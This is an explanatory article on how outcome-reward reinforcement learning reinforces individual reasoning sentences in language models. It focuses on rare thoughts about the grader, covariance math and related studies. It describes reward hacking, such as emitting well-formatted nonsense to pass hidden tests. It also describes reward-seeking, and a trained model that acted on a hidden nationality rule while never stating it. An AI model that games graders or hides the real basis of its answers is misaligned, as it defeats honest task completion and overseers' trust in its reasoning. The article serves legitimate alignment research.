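# When outcome rewards reinforce a single reasoning sentence: covariance, sampling noise and rare thoughts about the grader

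## How outcome rewards reach the sentences of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of the better attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, but the adjustment applies to every word of an attempt, including words that had nothing to do with its success. The reasoning therefore changes a great deal during training. It sometimes includes a remark about the scoring, such as a guess at what the tests will check. Whether training makes such remarks common or leaves them rare depends largely on statistics.

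### From tokens to a scored rollout

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is appended to form the new state.

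A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt at a prompt, including its reasoning and final answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token (textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training distributes credit within rollouts, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which work over many turns by running code or searching the web, routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. A fifteen-token sentence is less than a thousandth of a 20,000-token rollout.

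An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the result of a rollout and applies to all its tokens. The best-known example is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming tasks, a compiler ran the code against a fixed set of test cases. A second component, of equal weight, rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between prescribed tags, but the company deliberately put no constraint on what the model wrote there. A remark about the test cases therefore had no direct effect on the reward and received the same score as the rest of its rollout.

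### The policy-gradient update

The rule that turns scores into changes of the model goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. For a language model it changes each weight w, one of the adjustable numbers inside the network, by the following amount after a rollout:

change in w = α × (r − b) × Σₜ ∂ log π(yₜ) / ∂w

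Here r is the rollout's reward, b is a baseline, α is a small step size, and π(yₜ) is the probability of the t-th token given everything before it. The derivative gives the direction to move w to make that token more likely. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* describes the method as finding that direction for each token and then scaling it by how good the result was. The scaling factor is the *advantage*, r − b, where the baseline is usually the mean reward of other attempts at the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the log-probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it.

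Williams proved that, with a common step size, the average of these updates points along the gradient of expected reward. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output, because the probabilities at a position sum to 1 and so the baseline's contribution averages to zero: Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. The baseline does affect how widely individual updates scatter around their average, and Williams reported from experiments that a baseline tracking recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

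The same paper describes the method as measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, the algorithm in effect spreads "credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and Williams found this version especially slow. In reasoning models trained three decades later, the "past times" are the tokens of the chain of reasoning.

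### Group-relative advantages

For years the usual way to obtain a baseline was to train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Their algorithm samples a *group* of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. With G for the group size, the advantage of rollout i is

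Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token of the rollout gets this one number. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, the R1-Zero run 16.

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

They object to dividing by the standard deviation because it is smallest when nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, which gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. They also removed a division by rollout length, which in the original makes the push on each token weaker in a long rollout than in a short one. Both divisions change the weight of whole rollouts, so all tokens within a rollout still share one coefficient. GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can gain from one round of updates, and many versions penalise distance from an earlier copy of the model. Both measures act on probabilities,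 regardless of what a sentence is about.

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the dates in a text and returns them in a fixed format. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The model makes four attempts and only the first passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | The same, divided by the standard deviation |
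|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for pass-or-fail rewards. In a group with n⁺ successes and n⁻ failures, each success gets √(n⁻/n⁺) and each failure gets −√(n⁺/n⁻). Here those values are √3 and −1/√3, which match the last column.

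The reasoning in the winning rollout restates the task and lists the date formats to expect. It then includes a false remark that February 2100 will have 29 days, which the code never uses. The sentence "the hidden tests probably only check the output format" comes next, followed by the code. Without the division, every token in the rollout gets +0.75, so the false remark gets as much as the list of formats, even if the list is what made the code work. In the three failed rollouts, every token gets −0.25, including those in sound observations. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a rollout that guesses the right option in a multiple-choice question gets the same advantage as one in the same group that reasoned its way there.

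Tokens that receive equal credit can still move by different amounts. Williams showed that when a simple random unit outputs 1, which it does with probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to its weight is 1 − p (for an input of 1). The same expression holds for the raw score of a sampled token in a language model. An update therefore barely changes the score of a token that already had probability 0.99, but applies almost in full to one that had probability 0.01. Rare sentences tend to start with unlikely words and continue fairly predictably, so most of the update to them falls on their opening words.

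Zhang calls the shared advantage "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter rollouts, and counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that try to distribute credit more finely. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), a method from October, still starts from the shared coefficient and tries to improve it. Finding out whether a particular sentence earned its reward requires a different comparison, which Zhang defines as restoring the exact state just before the sentence, continuing from there both with it and with a substitute, and comparing the average rewards. Ordinary GRPO never does this and relies on repetition instead. The expected push on a sentence is the covariance between the sentence and the reward. A sentence unrelated to success appears in winning and losing rollouts alike, so its pushes tend to cancel, while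 one that appears more often in successful rollouts is reinforced on balance.

### Sentences about the grader

A *grader-directed sentence* is a sentence in a model's reasoning about what the scoring process checks or rewards, whether or not it is correct. Paraphrases count as the same sentence, so "The hidden tests probably only check the output format" and "whatever marks this will just look at the layout" are treated as one. "The user wants the year first" is not grader-directed, because it concerns the task. Such sentences do appear in models' reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, quotes reasoning that speculates about "hidden tests". Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) found signs of "grader awareness" rising during training in some coding environments.

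Schoen and Nitishinskaya use a wider term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It includes thoughts about being monitored, even if they don't concern a score. But it leaves out cases where the prompt itself fully describes the feedback, and a reasoning sentence about the grader would still be grader-directed in those cases.

Writing the sentence is not itself cheating. After the remark about the output format, the model in the example may print well-formatted nonsense and hope that it passes, which would be reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). It may equally take extra care over the format and parse the dates properly too. A model can also cheat without any such thought. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that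 has a narrow habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" and never reasons about the reward process.

The sentence also does not establish a settled disposition to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. In their illustration, a model late in training is asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata beside the request describes a "grader" that rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. To measure the disposition, they train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that imply opposite grader preferences and check whether each copy's behaviour follows the implied preference. They treat explicit reasoning about graders as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on a belief it never writes down, and what it writes often does not match what it then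 does. The training update acts on the sentence's tokens whether or not a disposition produced them.

### One rollout in ten thousand

Suppose the sentence about the output format, or a paraphrase of it, appears in one in ten thousand rollouts when training begins. The R1-Zero run used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. If the sentence's frequency never changed, it would appear in about one step in twenty, and about 530 times in the whole run. Each time, its tokens would receive whatever advantage the rollout containing it got. Would training strengthen a sentence this rare?

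DeepSeek-AI reported that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in R1-Zero's reflections during training, although the reward took no account of it. So outcome rewards can be followed by a marked change in a small feature of the reasoning. But "wait" was an easier case than a rare thought about the grader, because it was already present before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled answers to 500 mathematics questions from R1-Zero's base model and found a fair number of self-reflections, including some with "wait". They also found that self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy, which leaves open why it spread.

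Whether outcome rewards reinforce the rare sentence depends partly on its base rate, the number of training steps, the reward variance and the group size. The base rate q is the share of rollouts that contain the sentence, here 0.0001. Together with the number of training steps and the number of rollouts per step, it determines how often training pushes the sentence's probability up or down. The reward variance σ² is the variance of reward among rollouts of the same prompt, and it affects how much the push varies from one occasion to the next. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at a pass rate of 25% and zero on a prompt the model always or never solves. The group size G is the number of rollouts used to calculate the mean reward with which each rollout is compared.

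The answer also depends on the reward gap Δ, which is the mean reward of rollouts with the sentence minus the mean reward of rollouts without it, on the same prompt. The gap determines whether the sentence gains or loses on average, and the four quantities determine how clearly that effect stands out from chance. If rollouts pass 30% of the time with the sentence and 25% without it, Δ is 0.05, but 70% of the rollouts with the sentence still fail. If training subtracts a baseline of 0.25 from each reward and does not divide the result, it pushes the sentence down by 0.25 in each failing rollout and up by 0.75 in each passing one. The average push is 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.05 per appearance.

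## The expected push on a sentence is its covariance with reward

The average push of 0.05 per appearance in that example is the reward gap. The push per rollout also depends on how often the sentence appears and on what training does to the rollouts that lack it. We can calculate the push per rollout exactly using a model with just one adjustable number.

### A model with one adjustable number

Let S be 1 if a rollout contains the grader-directed sentence and 0 if it does not, and let R be the rollout's reward. One parameter, θ, sets the probability q of the sentence through its log-odds, and everything else about the model stays fixed:

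θ = log(q / (1 − q)), so that q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The derivative that REINFORCE uses, called the score, is 1 − q when the sentence appears, as for Williams's random unit, and −q when it does not. The expression S − q covers both cases. Multiplying it by the reward and averaging over rollouts gives the expected push, before the step size:

E[R(S − q)] = E[RS] − q·E[R] = Cov(S, R)

A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Write R₁ for the mean reward of rollouts with the sentence and R₀ for the mean reward of those without it, so that Δ = R₁ − R₀. Then E[RS] = qR₁ and E[R] = qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀, and therefore

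Cov(S, R) = qR₁ − q[qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀] = q(1 − q)Δ

The push has the same sign as the reward gap, which can be positive if, for instance, the remark leads the model to check something the tests examine. The factor q(1 − q) is the variance of S, and it can matter more than the gap. A sentence in 1% of rollouts with a gap of 0.10 gets an expected push of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.00099. A sentence in half of all rollouts with a gap of only 0.02 gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, about five times as much. The sentence that starts out in one rollout in ten thousand gets 0.000005 from a gap of 0.05. The push is zero for a sentence that appears in every rollout or in none, because rollouts with and without it can't be compared. These are pushes on the log-odds. Growth over thousands of steps has to be calculated separately, because q changes along the way.

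Williams's result that a baseline b does not change the expected push follows here from E[b(S − q)] = b(q − q) = 0. The baseline does change which rollouts the push comes from. Suppose that rollouts pass 30% of the time with the sentence that appears in 1% of them, and 20% of the time without it. With no baseline, the rollouts that contain the sentence contribute +0.00297 and the others contribute −0.00198, for a total of 0.00099. With the overall mean of 0.201 as the baseline, the rollouts that contain the sentence contribute 0.00098 and the other 99% contribute 0.00001. The total is the same, but nearly all of it now comes from the rollouts that contain the sentence.

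The group mean in GRPO departs slightly from this ideal because it includes the reward of the rollout being scored. For a group of G rollouts, multiplying the advantage by G/(G − 1) converts it to one whose baseline uses only the other rollouts (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*). Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its expected push is therefore (G − 1)/G of the correct size, or about 6% too small with 16 rollouts. The division adds another small bias. With pass-or-fail rewards, neither bias can reverse the sign of the expected push on a given prompt.

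### The decision inside a rollout

A real model does not decide at the start whether a rollout will contain the sentence. It reaches some point in its reasoning and either writes the sentence there or writes something else. Call the prompt and everything written so far the prefix, h. Let P(h) be the chance that a rollout reaches this prefix and π(s|h) the chance that the sentence comes next. Q(h, s) is the mean reward of rollouts that go on from h with the sentence, and V(h) is the mean reward of all rollouts that pass through h. The expected push on the sentence at that point is

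P(h) · π(s|h) · [Q(h, s) − V(h)]

V(h) averages over continuations with and without the sentence, so Q − V equals (1 − π) times the gap in expected reward between the two. The expected push is again q(1 − q)Δ, with both the rate and the gap measured after the prefix, multiplied by the probability of reaching that prefix. Zhang's comparison of continuations from a restored state would measure this gap.

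The expected push on a sentence can have the opposite sign to the difference in average reward between whole rollouts with and without it. Suppose the model gets stuck in 20% of rollouts on some prompt. When it is stuck, it often mentions what the hidden tests might check, and formatting the answer to match occasionally gets it to pass. When it is not stuck, it rarely makes the remark, and the remark makes no difference.

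| Situation | Share of rollouts | Rate of the sentence | Success with it | Success without it | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | +0.0018 |
| Not stuck | 80% | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Training reinforces the sentence where the model is stuck, even though rollouts containing it succeed less often overall. The sentence appears in 2.8% of all rollouts, and those succeed 37% of the time, against 67% for the rest. With this raw gap of about −30 points, the one-parameter formula gives a push of 0.028 × 0.972 × (−0.299) = −0.0081. But the rollouts with the sentence do badly mainly because the model was already stuck when it wrote it. Among stuck rollouts, the mean success rate is 11%, and those with the sentence reach 20%, so the push there is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.09 = +0.0018.

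This happens even though every token in a rollout shares one advantage. The overall success rate is 66.2%, so a stuck rollout with the sentence has an average advantage of 0.20 − 0.662 = −0.462. Training therefore penalises the sentence when it appears in a stuck rollout, but it penalises the alternatives more, because stuck rollouts without the sentence average −0.562 and are nine times as common. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when an update lowers the score of one token, the lost probability goes to all the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had. The grader-directed sentence therefore gains some of the probability the alternatives lose. Per stuck rollout, its own appearances contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.462) = −0.042, and the penalties on everything else contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.562 = +0.051. The net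 effect is +0.009, and multiplying by the 20% of rollouts that get stuck gives the 0.0018 in the table.

The raw covariance of −0.0081 is the sum of +0.0018 from within the two situations and −0.0099 from the contrast between them. The second part reflects that training discourages getting stuck, since stuck rollouts succeed 11% of the time and the others 80%. If an update reweights whole rollouts in proportion to their advantages, the total number of grader-directed sentences falls at first because the model gets stuck less often, but the sentence becomes more likely whenever the model does get stuck. Someone who only counted these sentences during training would see a decline, and might be surprised by how often they appear on harder problems.

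The separation depends on the network treating the two situations differently. If the same weights govern the sentence in both, the push on those weights is the sum of the last column. This sum is still positive, so the remark would also become more common in rollouts where it is useless.

### Differences between prompts

Prompts are like prefixes in this calculation, except that the training data fix how often each one occurs. Suppose the model passes 10% of the time on hard prompts and writes the sentence in 5% of those rollouts, while on easy prompts it passes 90% of the time and writes the sentence in 0.1%. Suppose also that the sentence has no effect on success on any prompt. If we pooled all the rollouts, those with the sentence would pass far less often than those without it. But training can't make hard prompts rarer in the way it could make stuck prefixes rarer, so the difference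 in pass rates between hard and easy prompts adds nothing to the expected push.

This is easy to see with GRPO's separate baseline for each prompt, but it also holds with one baseline for the whole batch. On each prompt, S − q averages zero, and so does any constant times S − q. With a shared baseline of 0.5, rollouts on a hard prompt have an average advantage of −0.4 whether or not they contain the sentence, so the pushes from rollouts with and without it cancel on average.

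They do not cancel in a single batch, where the sentence may appear once more or once less than expected. Each extra or missing appearance has a larger effect with the shared baseline. On the hard prompts, the mean squared advantage is 0.25 with the shared baseline and 0.09 with the prompt's own mean, so the variance of the push from each appearance is almost three times as large. The extra variance comes entirely from the prompt's difficulty.

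### One sentence, many wordings

So far S has marked "the sentence", but an exact string of words almost never recurs. Suppose a grader-directed sentence is fifteen tokens long and the model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens at each position. Each wording then accounts for about one in 33,000 of the sentence's appearances. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, with about 530 appearances, a particular wording has less than a 2% chance of occurring even once.

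The identity holds even if the exact string never recurs, because S can mark any property of the text, including membership in a class of paraphrases. The probability of the class is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its covariance with reward is the sum of their covariances with reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) similarly add up the probabilities of sampled responses with the same final answer to measure how varied a model's solutions are.

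Opposing pushes can cancel when different thoughts are counted together. Suppose that 0.3% of rollouts contain some version of "the tests probably check the output format" and score 10 points above the prompt's average. Another 0.7% contain some version of "the tests won't cover the edge cases" and score 5 points below it. Their contributions to the covariance are +0.00030 and −0.00035. If a classifier labels both as grader-directed reasoning, the total push on that category is almost zero, even though training strengthens one idea and weakens the other.

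The sum also leaves open how a push on one wording reaches the rest. If every wording had its own parameter, making one more likely would take probability away from everything else, including its paraphrases. A neural network behaves differently because its wordings share weights. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the first-order rule for a response yᵢ to a prompt x:

rate of change of log π(yᵢ|x) = η Σⱼ Aⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

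The sum runs over the sampled responses, Aⱼ is the advantage of response j, and η is the step size. Each g is a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The dot product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is large and positive when the same weight changes make both responses more likely. The calculation also applies to wordings that no rollout contained. If "the hidden tests probably only check the output format" appears in a successful rollout, then "whatever marks this will just look at the layout" also becomes more likely, to the extent that the two depend on the same weights.

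The dot products can also be nonzero between sentences that are not paraphrases of each other. For example, "the user wants the year first" is about the task, but it may well share weights with a remark about the required format, so a reward for one could make the other more likely. The effect can also oppose the rewards. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that if the gradients of all sampled responses are similar enough and those of the failed ones are large enough, every sampled response becomes less likely, including the successful ones. A sentence with a positive gap could therefore become less likely because of the text around it.

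The one-parameter model leaves all of this out because its sentence has no neighbours. The same simplification is common in work on how training changes the variety of a model's output. Petrenko and colleagues derive a formula that keeps the dot products between different tokens, then set those products to zero, arguing that the simpler formula captures the dominant behaviour. That is harder to assume for a single rare sentence, because it appears so rarely that spillover from common sentences could easily outweigh the effect of its own appearances.

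### The same identity in evolution

George Price showed the same identity in evolutionary biology in 1970: selection changes the average value of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness, an individual's relative contribution to the next generation. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that this covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness against it. For a trait that is either present or absent, this product has the same form as q(1 − q)Δ. The paper also stresses that the equation is true by definition and cannot predict anything without a model of what determines fitness.

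Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the equation to language models. Each individual is a prompt-response pair, and its fitness ω is the ratio of its probability after an update to its probability before. The trait can be any measurable property of the text. If the trait depends only on the text, the change in its average is exactly Cov(ω, trait). If an update multiplies each rollout's probability by roughly 1 + ηA, this covariance becomes η·Cov(S, R), the formula for the sentence.

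Their first experiment used a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, so they could calculate every term exactly. Rewards depended on a hidden quality score. The trait had no effect on reward, but the experimenters varied its correlation with quality. Over repeated GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation reproduced these changes.

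They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt mentioned an answer that "another person suggested". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. After each of 100 updates, they estimated the covariance from sampled responses to 512 other questions, all with wrong suggestions. The running total of these estimates closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion.

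So a habit can spread because it correlates with reward, even though the reward criteria don't include it. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soubki and colleagues calculated ω from the model before and after each update and so already knew how training had reweighted the responses. The match confirms that the accounting works with sampled data, but it doesn't test whether the reweighting can be predicted from rewards alone, which is the purpose of q(1 − q)Δ.

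### The covariance law for entropy

That second claim has had a harder test in research on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It often drops sharply early in reinforcement learning, and the rollouts then become so alike that training has little left to compare. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the drop to a covariance:

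change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Here π is the probability of a token at a given position and Δz is the change in its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the result by approximating entropy as a linear function of the logits, with a slope of −π(log π − mean log π) for each token. Multiplying each slope by the change in that logit and adding up the products gives the covariance with a minus sign.

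So far, the law describes only the effect of a given set of logit changes, Δz. Predicting entropy from rewards takes a second step, which is to work out Δz from the rewards. Under plain gradient ascent, Δz is proportional to π times the advantage. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, Δz is proportional to the advantage alone. The formula for the sentence combines the same two steps, with S in place of log π.

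Under this law, reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* puts the threshold at a probability of e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. With an entropy of 1, the threshold is 37%, far above the probability of the first word of a rare remark about the grader. Reinforcing the remark therefore raises entropy at that position even while the average over all tokens falls, so the average entropy that developers commonly log during training would not show the increase.

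Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance term and the measured entropy changes "matched exactly", but later tests did not find such a close match. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO under five settings and recorded both the plain and natural-gradient versions of the covariance. Their rank correlations with the actual entropy change were generally small. The researchers suspect that the optimizer is the cause. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers typically use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent history of its gradients, so the logits no longer move in simple proportion to the advantages.

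Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found the same weakness in three models, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.08, but they think the law fails because it treats entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch. They derived a formula that works position by position and accounts for clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round, and its rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.72. Since this formula also calculates the change from the advantage and a simple gradient step, the optimizer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Much of the error seems to come from averaging over very different positions.

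*Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits that reading. The researchers tracked the covariance token by token over 50 training steps and found that a tiny fraction of tokens dominated the total. The values were about 11.5 at the top 0.01% of tokens and below 0.6 at the top 20%. Tokens with unusually low probabilities, such as the opening words of a rare sentence, are natural candidates for such extremes. The paper's proposed method, which shrinks the updates to extreme tokens, would probably also weaken the push, up or down, on a rare thought about the grader.

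Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the first part of the law on its own. They measured how the logits changed between successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and used those changes to compute the covariance. The predicted entropy change had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases, a rank correlation of 0.986 with the observed change, and a median error of about 13%. They ran each configuration only once and used a single model family, but the correlation is much higher than the earlier ones. The covariance predicts the entropy change very well once the logit changes are known, so the unreliable step is the one from advantages to logit changes.

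The formula for the sentence depends on that same step. The sign of the result is a reasonable guide to the direction of the average push, and the artificial policy of Soubki and colleagues moved in the predicted direction. The predicted size is much less certain in a large network trained with AdamW. A predicted push of zero also doesn't guarantee that nothing will change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, point out that if rewards are coin flips, every covariance with the advantage is zero and entropy should stay constant. In their experiments entropy changed, which they attribute mainly to clipping.

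Clipping matters particularly for rare sentences. It has no effect on the first update from a batch of rollouts, but many training runs make several updates from the same batch. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.001 in a successful rollout gets no further push from that batch once its probability passes 0.0012. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found them mostly on low-probability tokens. Petrenko and colleagues showed that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the computed ratios of new to old probabilities slightly too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, so unlikely words gain less from successful rollouts and receive more of the penalty from failed ones. In such a run, the opening words of a rare sentence would gain less than q(1 − q)Δ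 implies, even if the reward gap were exactly as measured.

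## Why rollouts with a thought about the grader might score higher

The push q(1 − q)Δ is zero if the reward gap Δ is zero, however common the sentence is. The scoring program never reads the reasoning, so a remark about hidden tests can be correlated with higher rewards only through its connection to the rest of the rollout.

### Four ways a sentence can relate to reward

The sentence may improve the answer. In the date-finding task, a model that has just written "the hidden tests probably only check the output format" may take more care over the format, and so pass more often. Or the model may have already decided to match the format, and the sentence just describes that plan. The sentence and success may instead share a cause, such as a close reading of the task that both prompts the sentence and prevents mistakes in the code. It is also possible that the sentence makes no difference or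 lowers the reward. If the tests also cover impossible dates, for instance, the sentence could lead the model to skip a check it needed.

Apart from small numerical differences, a language model computes the same thing whenever it receives the same text, so two rollouts of one prompt differ only because the sampling program drew different tokens. If a decision is "already made" in one rollout but not in another, some earlier token caused the difference, even if it looked innocuous.

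Suppose 10% of the rollouts on a prompt contain the sentence, and these pass 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Three different mechanisms can produce these figures.

| Source of the gap | What happens | Words that become more likely | Share of rollouts with the sentence once the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence helps | 10% of rollouts include it by chance, and it raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% | The sentence's own opening words | Whatever it had reached by then |
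| By-product | 10% of rollouts commit early to matching the format, which raises the pass rate to 60%, and then always mention the tests | The earlier words that led to the commitment | 100% |
| Shared cause | 20% of rollouts read the task closely and pass 60% of the time, and half of these mention the tests; the others pass 37.5% of the time | The earlier words that led to the close reading | 50% |

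In all three cases, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so an update that multiplies each rollout's probability by 1 + ηA raises the sentence's share of rollouts by 0.018η. The update uses only the sampled text and its rewards, which don't show whether a rollout would have passed without the sentence. The mechanisms differ in which words the update makes more likely. If the sentence has no effect once the earlier text is fixed, the update on average doesn't directly change the probability of the sentence's words given that text, and the sentence becomes more common because the text that leads to it does.

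These explanations also differ in when the sentence stops spreading. Suppose the sentence helps at first, but the model then learns to check the format whether or not it has written the sentence. Rollouts with and without it now pass equally often, so the reward stops making the sentence more common but doesn't make it rarer either. If it had reached 70% of rollouts by then, it could stay near 70% even though it no longer affects the score. If the sentence is a by-product of some decision, it stops spreading when every rollout makes that decision. If the sentence and the higher score both come from reading the task closely, it stops spreading when every rollout does so.

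### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) calls reasoning "vestigial" if it correlated with high reward during training but serves no purpose for the model. A model can often make a simple decision either by writing out its reasons or within a single forward pass (the run of the network that produces one token), and both earn the same reward. Biddulph describes the two methods as competing, so the amount of explicit reasoning that survives depends on how common it was at the start and how hard it is to learn to make the decision in a single pass. Once the model has learned to do that, writing out the reasons no longer correlates with reward.

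The main evidence comes from a loan-approval experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented loan applications. The prompt asked the model to judge who was likely to repay, but the reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The trained model followed this rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications and never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it treated a $1,090 shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American. Arditi and colleagues remark that training can hardly reinforce a line of reasoning that never appears, which is the case q = 0 in the formula.

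At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to answer immediately. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% of the time with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would score about 50%, so without its reasoning the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format and concluded that the reasoning was vestigial because the model could mostly do without it, which is a generous reading of these results.

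Another test of the same model suggests that the written reasoning has more influence on the answer. Arditi and colleagues took reasoning that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and had the model complete the answer. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, matching the old reasoning rather than the new prompt. When the model could add more reasoning before answering, 75% stayed the same. One commenter suggested that the model decides based on nationality, writes a justification, and then reads its answer off the justification because that was always reliable in training. On this account, the decision shapes the reasoning, which then determines the answer. A thought about the grader could likewise result from a decision the model has already made and still affect its answer.

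The same study tests directly, if roughly, whether the sign of the gap matters. The researchers repeated the training with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule they measured, before training, the correlation between using the attribute in the reasoning and answering correctly. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when this correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. Biddulph illustrates the negative case with a rule that approves only applicants who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that brings up income will usually count a surplus in the applicant's favour and so get the answer wrong. The shifts were modest, and measuring them depended on another model's judgement of whether the reasoning really used the attribute.

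A commenter on Biddulph's post objected that useless text would mostly disappear if developers trained long enough with only outcome rewards and a length penalty, and tested the model on familiar inputs. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but warned that it could also encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. The objection is strongest for long passages. If the penalty is 0.1 of reward per 10,000 tokens, a useless 3,000-token passage lowers the reward by 0.03, which is comparable to a real reward gap. A fifteen-token remark lowers it by only 0.00015, less than 1/300 of a gap of 0.05. Unless the remark sets off a long digression, a length penalty would remove it very slowly, if at all.

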